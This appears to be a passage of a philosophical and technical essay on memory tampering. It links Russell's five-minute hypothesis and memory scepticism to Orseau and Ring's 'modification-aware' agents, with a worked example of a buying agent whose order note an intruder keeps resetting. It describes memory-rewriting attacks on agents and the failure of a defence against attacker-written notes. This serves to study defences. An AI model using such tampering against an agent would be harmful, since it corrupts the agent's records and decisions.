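Russell described a more general form of this problem in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He pointed out that everything that makes up a memory belief happens in the present, so it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, with a population that "remembered" an unreal past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* notes that tree rings, rust on cars and the ruins of Rome would then be misleading too. An outside record therefore can't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis already accounts for the record.

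In *Skepticism and Memory*, Moon contrasts Russell's hypothesis with a milder case, in which a demon plants false recollections but leaves alone what people know without recalling any event, such as their own phone number. The milder case resembles an intruder who rewrites an agent's memory but not its code, so the agent still has the witness's public key. Russell's hypothesis is closer to an intruder who can rewrite everything.

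Even if the past is real, a separate worry is that checking memory seems to require memory. In Moon's version, any argument for the reliability of memory is either so complicated that we need memory to follow it or so simple that it proves little. He illustrates this with an example from Roy Harrod. Someone sees a flash of lightning and remembers that such flashes end quickly, and the flash does end. This success slightly supports the reliability of memory without circular reasoning. But to add a second success, the person has to remember the first.

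If the buying agent finds that entry 400 matches a supplier's signed answer, it has some evidence for entry 400 at that moment. But a note that 200 earlier entries also matched is just another entry in its memory. To rely on that count, the agent would have to keep it in trusted state.

### Replies to the sceptic

Moon doesn't think this circularity always matters. He is sympathetic to the philosopher Michael Bergmann's view that we may use memory to support our trust in memory unless we already seriously doubted it, or should have. He also questions whether we have to know that a faculty is reliable before we can learn anything from it. It may be enough that we have no good reason to doubt the faculty. A child can know that there are cookies in front of him without having considered whether his eyesight is reliable.

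These replies don't help an agent that suspects an intruder, since it already has a reason to doubt its memory. Moon accepts that doubts about particular kinds of memory can be justified. People who study a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream" often wrongly recall that "sleep" was on it. Someone who knows about this experiment shouldn't trust that recollection, but can still trust their memory of being in a laboratory. An agent could likewise distrust the notes it made after reading strangers' documents without rejecting its whole log.

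Richard Brandt argued in 1955 that memory is reliable because this is the only acceptable explanation for why so many of our beliefs about the past fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Russell's hypothesis also explains why they fit, and that we need memory to know that they fit because we can't survey them all at once.

The objection about surveying beliefs applies less to a program, because it can compare thousands of entries with outside records in one uninterrupted computation. But the program still has to store intermediate results, just as it has to store a challenge until the answer arrives. Moon makes a similar point about people, who would have to remember which explanation they were considering.

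Norman Malcolm and Sydney Shoemaker argued that nobody could be competent at making statements about the past unless most of those statements were true. The usual objection is that we know about this competence only by remembering statements we have made. Language models suggest another difficulty, since a model that reads an invented transcript can talk fluently about purchases it never made. A defender of the argument could answer that the model became competent by training on text about a real past, but this would not make its memory of the purchases any more reliable.

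Don Locke argued that doubting memory is self-defeating, because our examples of its mistakes come from memory. This makes it hard for sceptics to support their case, but they could still be right.

Sven Bernecker's reply is probably the closest to how a security designer works. He thinks we can know something about the past if we can rule out the relevant alternatives, which ordinarily don't include Russell's hypothesis, just as a table counts as flat even if a microscope would show bumps in it. A designer similarly lists what an intruder could plausibly do and adds checks against those attacks. Bernecker's view oddly implies that we could know particular facts about the past without knowing that there was a past. This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but it matters less to a designer, who is more likely to go wrong by leaving a realistic attack off the list.

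Russell himself replied that we can't in practice doubt that we got up this morning, whatever a sceptic might say in theory. This describes people's psychology but doesn't provide evidence about the past. It also doesn't apply to artificial agents, because a designer can write a program that doubts every entry in its memory.

### Whether the past itself can be evidence

According to the indistinguishability argument, a genuine memory and a forged one can leave an agent in the same state. Weatherson (2015) argues in *Memory, Belief and Time* that two agents in the same present state can still have different evidence, because a fact an agent once learned can remain part of its evidence.

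Frank Arntzenius describes a puzzle about a traveller, here called Hugh, who goes to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea, depending on a fair coin. If he goes by sea, the guardians replace his memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If he goes by the mountains, they leave his memory alone. Hugh will remember the mountains in either case, so many philosophers say he should end up only 50% confident that he went that way. *What if I went by the Sea?*, a blog post on the puzzle, holds instead that a traveller who really went by the mountains should stay confident that he did, even though the sea route would have left him with the same evidence.

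Even if this is right about what Hugh may believe, an agent that computes its action from $m$ will choose the same action whether $m$ is genuine or forged.

Weatherson's view also suits human memory better than an agent's stored notes. He distinguishes remembering something from hearing it from someone else. *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the opposing view that remembering is like reading your own diary, so you need some reason to trust whoever wrote it. One objection to the diary view is that it treats two remembered beliefs as equally justified once we forget that we had better reasons for one of them. Many agents' notes do have this fault, because they often don't record where a claim came from.

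Weatherson adds a friend, Laurie, who watches Hugh's journey through a camera in his glasses. The guardians can't alter her memory, so she is an outside record. Hugh could phone her from Shangri La, but guardians who can replace his memories could also give him a false memory of the call. Her answer helps him only if he can use it before they change his memory of it.

### What independent records add

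To hide a false entry, an intruder has to make every record the agent might consult agree with it. If the entry is an invented order for bolts, the agent could compare it with the supplier's invoice, the bank's statement and the haulier's delivery note. The intruder would need access to all three and have to make the dates, prices and reference numbers match.

As a rough example, suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has falsified the entry and, if they have, a 10% chance that they also managed to alter any given outside record to match, independently of the others. Suppose also that a true entry always matches. If records from three organisations all match the entry, the chance that it is false falls from 1% to about 1 in 100,000. But if the three organisations all copy their records from one database, an intruder has to alter only that database, and the chance is about 1 in 1,000.

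Agreement between records counts for little unless the records already have some credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar view to C. I. Lewis, who thought that beliefs which fit together can strengthen support they already have. Agreement between notes an attacker wrote adds nothing, as the failure of the majority-based defence A-MemGuard showed.

Independent records also can't make Russell's hypothesis less likely than an ordinary past. The calculation works because a limited intruder often fails to alter every record, whereas Russell's hypothesis predicts exactly the records we have. Independent records don't replace trusted state in the agent either. An intruder who controls the memory where the agent receives all three answers can write matching answers there, so a match leaves the chance that the entry is false at 1%.

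## Acting when memory cannot be checked

An agent that receives every answer through a memory someone else controls still has to choose its next action. It doesn't know what it has done before or how many steps have passed, and has only its current memory $m$, which it knows may be false. Orseau and Ring call an agent designed for this situation *modification-aware*. Their first result is that such an agent must sometimes act at random.

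### An environment that defeats every deterministic agent

The third theorem of Orseau and Ring describes an environment in which a uniformly random agent does better than any deterministic one. The environment works as follows:

1. At step 1, it pays nothing, whatever the agent does, and sets the agent's memory to a fixed state $o_0$.
2. At step 2, it stores the agent's action, $a_2$, pays nothing, and sets the memory to $o_0$ again.
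3. At every later step, it compares the agent's action with $a_2$. If they are the same, it pays nothing and sets the memory to $o_0$. If they differ, it pays 1 and sets the memory to a different state, $o_1$.

A deterministic agent finds $o_0$ at step 2 and chooses $a_2 = \pi(o_0)$. At step 3 it finds $o_0$ again, so it repeats the action and earns nothing. The same happens at every later step, so its total reward is zero, however much computing power it has.

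From step 3 onwards, an agent that picks uniformly among four actions matches $a_2$ a quarter of the time. The proof gives its average reward per step as $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, so 1/4. This seems to be a slip, because 1/4 is the probability of a match and the environment rewards the agent when the actions differ. The average should be $1 - 1/|A|$, or 3/4.

The theorem holds with either figure, since it requires only a lasting gap between the two agents. But the corrected figure fits better with the paper's claim that a deterministic agent can be "arbitrarily worse". With 100 actions, the corrected gap is 0.99 per step, compared with 0.01 under the printed formula.

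An agent can do better still by tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2 when it finds $o_0$ and always taking action 3 when it finds $o_1$. Its action at step 2 was 1 or 2, so once it reaches $o_1$ it receives a reward of 1 at every step. It misses one reward on average before getting there, and collects about 997 in 1,000 steps.

A deterministic agent with a trustworthy clock could earn 998 by taking one action at step 2 and another at every later step. Randomness therefore substitutes for some of the trusted state the agent lacks. The randomness must be fresh, because an agent that computes its "random" choices from its memory and a secret key makes the same choice whenever it finds $o_0$, and earns nothing.

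Orseau and Ring compare their result to game theory, where a player may need to randomise so that an opponent can't exploit a fixed move. They suggest that random policies may be necessary in our universe. But random policies do worse in some environments. If the environment rewarded repeating $a_2$ instead, a deterministic agent would receive a reward of 1 per step and the uniformly random agent 1/4.

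### How often to place an order

The same effect appears in an ordinary purchase. Suppose the buying agent's only memory is a note reading "No order placed", and it has 20 opportunities to order a part. There is a 90% chance that nobody tampers with the note, so it changes after the first order and the agent stops. There is a 10% chance that an intruder restores the original note after every order. The first order is worth £100, each duplicate loses £40, and delay costs nothing.

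The agent can't tell these cases apart or count its opportunities, so its policy comes down to one number, the probability $p$ of ordering whenever it finds the note. The chance that it orders at least once is $1-(1-p)^{20}$ in both cases, and under attack it places $20p$ orders on average. The expected value works out at

$$104\left(1-(1-p)^{20}\right) - 80p \text{ pounds}.$$

| Chance of ordering each time | Chance of getting the part | Average orders under attack | Expected value |
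|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | £0 |
| 16% | 97% | 3.2 | £88 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 10 | £64 |
| 100% | 100% | 20 | £24 |

The best deterministic policy is to always order, which is worth £24. Ordering with a probability of about 16% is worth £88, because the agent has many chances to order if its memory is accurate, and an intruder can cause only a few duplicate orders. If delay were expensive, the best probability would be higher.

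### Choosing the policy in advance

This calculation follows Orseau and Ring's definition of the best modification-aware agent. A random policy $\tilde\pi(a \mid m)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ when the agent finds memory $m$. The best policy is the one that maximises

$$\sum_\nu \rho(\nu)\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi,\nu}\!\left[\sum_t \gamma_t\, u(o_t)\right],$$

where $\rho(\nu)$ is the prior weight of environment $\nu$, $u(o_t)$ is the utility of what the environment returns at step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount that makes later utility count for less. The expectation covers everything that might really happen, including changes to the memory, but the policy itself can depend only on $m$.

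Orseau and Ring find this definition not very informative because it doesn't tell an agent how probable its current memory is. They want the agent to be able to work out which environment it is probably in and act accordingly. A designer who could compute the maximisation wouldn't need that probability, as the purchase shows, but it covers every possible policy and is far too large to compute in general.

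### The probability of finding a given memory

A simple proposal is to give memory $m$ a probability of about $2^{-K(m)}$, where $K$ is the shortest-program length, as before. Simple memories are then more probable than complicated ones, and the probabilities sum to at most 1. But they don't indicate which environment produced the memory.

Orseau and Ring therefore begin with a passive agent, which only observes. For each environment $q$, with prior weight $w_q$, they add up the discounts for all the steps at which $q$ would produce $m$:

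$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t, \qquad \Gamma = \sum_t \gamma_t.$$

Here $q_t$ is the memory that environment $q$ produces at step $t$. An environment that always produces $m$ contributes its full weight $w_q$. One that produces each possible memory exactly once, and produces $m$ at step $T$, contributes only $w_q\gamma_T/\Gamma$.

Suppose there are two equally likely environments, one that always produces memory A and one that alternates between A and B, starting with A. Let the discount halve at each step, so that $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$ and $\Gamma = 1$. The alternating environment produces A at odd steps, whose discounts add up to 2/3, and B at even steps, whose discounts add up to 1/3. The probability of finding A is therefore $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac56$, and an agent that finds A should assign probability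 3/5 to being in the constant environment.

An agent that finds B knows it is in the alternating environment, but has to guess the step. With this discount, the chance that it is at step 2 is 75%. If the discount shrinks by only 1% per step, the chance is about 2%. Nothing the agent has observed supports one probability over the other.

Some discount is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many steps can't add up to 1. Orseau and Ring use the same $\gamma_t$ here as in the agent's utility, which seems to confuse caring less about late steps with thinking them less likely. Reusing the discount is easier to defend if the resulting numbers measure how much a choice matters. When an action affects only the next reward, the policy with the highest expected utility weights each environment and step by $w_q\gamma_t$.

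They also consider counting only the first time each environment produces a memory, which would remove the need for a discount. They doubt that this would reflect the memory's real probability. In the example, an agent that finds A would think the two environments equally likely, although one produces A twice as often.

### A memory of a thousand ones

Suppose the agent finds a string of 1,000 ones. The "static" environment for this string produces it at every step, so its discounts add up to $\Gamma$ and it contributes its full prior weight. That weight is about $2^{-K(1000)}$, because the program has to contain the number 1,000. The "print ones" environment produces one 1 at step 1, two at step 2, and so on. Its program is shorter because it doesn't need that number, but it produces the string only at step 1,000, so it contributes $w_q\gamma_{1000}/\Gamma$.

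If the discount halves at every step, $\gamma_{1000}$ is $2^{-1000}$ and the static environment is overwhelmingly more probable. Orseau and Ring also suggest the discount $\gamma_t = 2^{-K(t)}$, which falls about as slowly as a discount can. The two environments then have roughly equal weight, because encoding the number 1,000 reduces the weight as much in the discount as it did in the static environment's program. So the choice of discount determines whether the agent believes it has lived through 1,000 steps or has no idea how many there have been.

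The slower discount is odd in a different way, because it favors step numbers with short descriptions. An agent using it would think it was more likely to be at step 1,048,576, which is $2^{20}$, than at most nearby steps.

### When the agent's own actions matter

An agent's actions affect which memories it will find later, and this leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it finds a new memory. At that step it won't remember the current one, so it will have to consider every earlier memory that could have led there. What it did on finding those memories depends on the same kind of calculation. AIXI avoids this regress because it knows its past and only has to work out its future.

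Suppose the buying agent finds the note "No order placed" and wants to know how likely it is that there is an intruder, so that it can choose its policy. That probability depends on the policy it chooses. If it always orders, it finds the note once when there is no intruder and 20 times when there is one. Counting every occasion equally, 69% of the times it finds the note are under attack. If it orders 16% of the time, it finds the note about six times when there is no intruder, and the share under attack falls to 27%.

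An agent might assume it has followed some policy, find the best response, and repeat until the answer stops changing. But in the environment from the third theorem, this never settles on a deterministic policy. If the agent assumes it took action 1 at step 2, it should now take action 2. But if it takes action 2 on finding $o_0$, it would also have done so at step 2, so it should now take something else.

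Orseau and Ring stop the regress by counting every sequence of actions equally, whatever the agent's policy:

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_t \gamma_t\, \frac{N_t(q,m)}{|A|^t},$$

where $N_t(q,m)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which environment $q$ produces $m$. This amounts to assuming that the agent has acted uniformly at random until now. For the buying agent, it means a 50% chance of ordering on each occasion. Without a discount over the 20 opportunities, the probability of an intruder is then 53%, whether the agent's real policy is to order always or hardly ever.

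The static and print-ones environments ignore actions, so their contributions don't change. Suppose a 1 means "wait" and the agent's policy is always to wait. After 1,000 steps in the copycat environment, the agent finds 1,000 ones in its record. The formula treats this as just one of $2^{1000}$ possible action sequences, though the agent was certain to produce it. The agent would therefore dismiss an accurate record as almost certainly false.

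Orseau and Ring say their formula may be the best hope for a possibly intractable problem. They doubt that any assignment of these probabilities is the right one, and the buying agent gives good reason to agree. Its chance of facing an intruder is 10% if each environment counts once, and otherwise 27%, 53% or 69%, depending on what it assumes about its past behaviour. The best policy is still to order about 16% of the time whichever figure the agent accepts, because the policy's calculation used only the chance of an intruder at the start.

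### Selecting the agent from outside

Orseau and Ring's companion paper on space-time embedded intelligence takes this approach for agents whose code can change as well as their memory. It writes $\pi_t$ for the agent's entire state at step $t$, including its code and memory, and gives each sequence of states the value

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t}) \left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right].$$

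The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs up to some maximum length. The equation refers to the true sequence of states, but only the evaluator needs that sequence. The definition does not assume that the agent's history is intact, and the agent may remember none of those states.

This also removes the regress. Orseau and Ring compare programs by how well each would do, without prescribing how the agent should reason about itself, so the best program may or may not reason about itself. In one of their examples, the agent is a pattern of cells in a simulated grid, and its utility is 1 for as long as a part they call its heart survives. Patterns moving in from elsewhere in the grid can destroy the heart, so the best program is the one that keeps it intact longest on average, whether or not that program contains a statement of its goal.

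Wyeth and Hutter's objection that the theory assumes too little to be useful applies here, because almost all the difficulty is in specifying $\rho$, which describes how the world will treat the agent. The buying agent's problem was easy only because it had two possible environments with known probabilities. Orseau and Ring admit they have very little insight into $\rho$ for the real universe. The equation is therefore a good standard for judging an agent that can't trust its memory but offers little help in building one.

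### Later theories

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the wider problem of agents that are part of the world they act on and must reason about themselves as made of modifiable parts. Most later mathematical work has studied other aspects of this problem and assumed that the agent's history cannot be modified.

Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. An agent unsure of its past actions would need this kind of ability. They prove that these predictions can fail even in a trivial environment that returns each action as the next observation, if an adversary selects the actions. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose those actions itself. A standard adjustment to the probabilities restores learning in deterministic environments. The theory assumes that the agent always remembers its complete history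 of actions and observations.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) comes closer to the memory problem by allowing something to change the agent's actions. In one example, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits and makes the robot misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter's "hardened" version recalculates at every step which actions it really chose, much as the replay does. It can then attribute the difference between what it chose and what it did to the room. This requires accurate observations, because the agent recalculates its choices from them.

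The agent in Wyeth's newer proposal predicts its own actions and plans only one step ahead, so it can learn that it won't always act as intended. But an agent like this that wants to swim to another island may refuse to jump in, because it isn't sure that it will choose to swim once it is in the water. Wyeth gives a theorem on when such an agent would act almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. The agent also relies on an intact history, since the corruption affects its actions but not its memory.

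*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton that runs inside the environment's state. The size of the agent's internal state limits what it can remember and compute. It can't keep a complete history for long, so the theory doesn't assume one. A larger memory would solve this problem, but it wouldn't prevent someone from rewriting what is stored.

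*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the most extensive recent theory. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and use what they know about themselves to predict similar agents. This creates a regress in which each agent predicts the other's predictions. The theory avoids this with a fixed-point predictor, one that already takes into account universes whose agents use that same predictor, so an agent can use it without simulating an endless exchange.

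The regress in Orseau and Ring's problem is between a single agent's past and future, but a fixed point might help there too. In the environment from their third theorem, for example, an agent's choosing uniformly when it finds $o_0$ is consistent with its having chosen uniformly at step 2. Meulemans and colleagues don't attempt this. They leave out environments that modify an agent's policy, and their agents update their beliefs on an entire life history, described as "a single, unbroken sequence of interactions". If someone deleted ten interactions from that sequence, the agent would treat the shorter history as complete.
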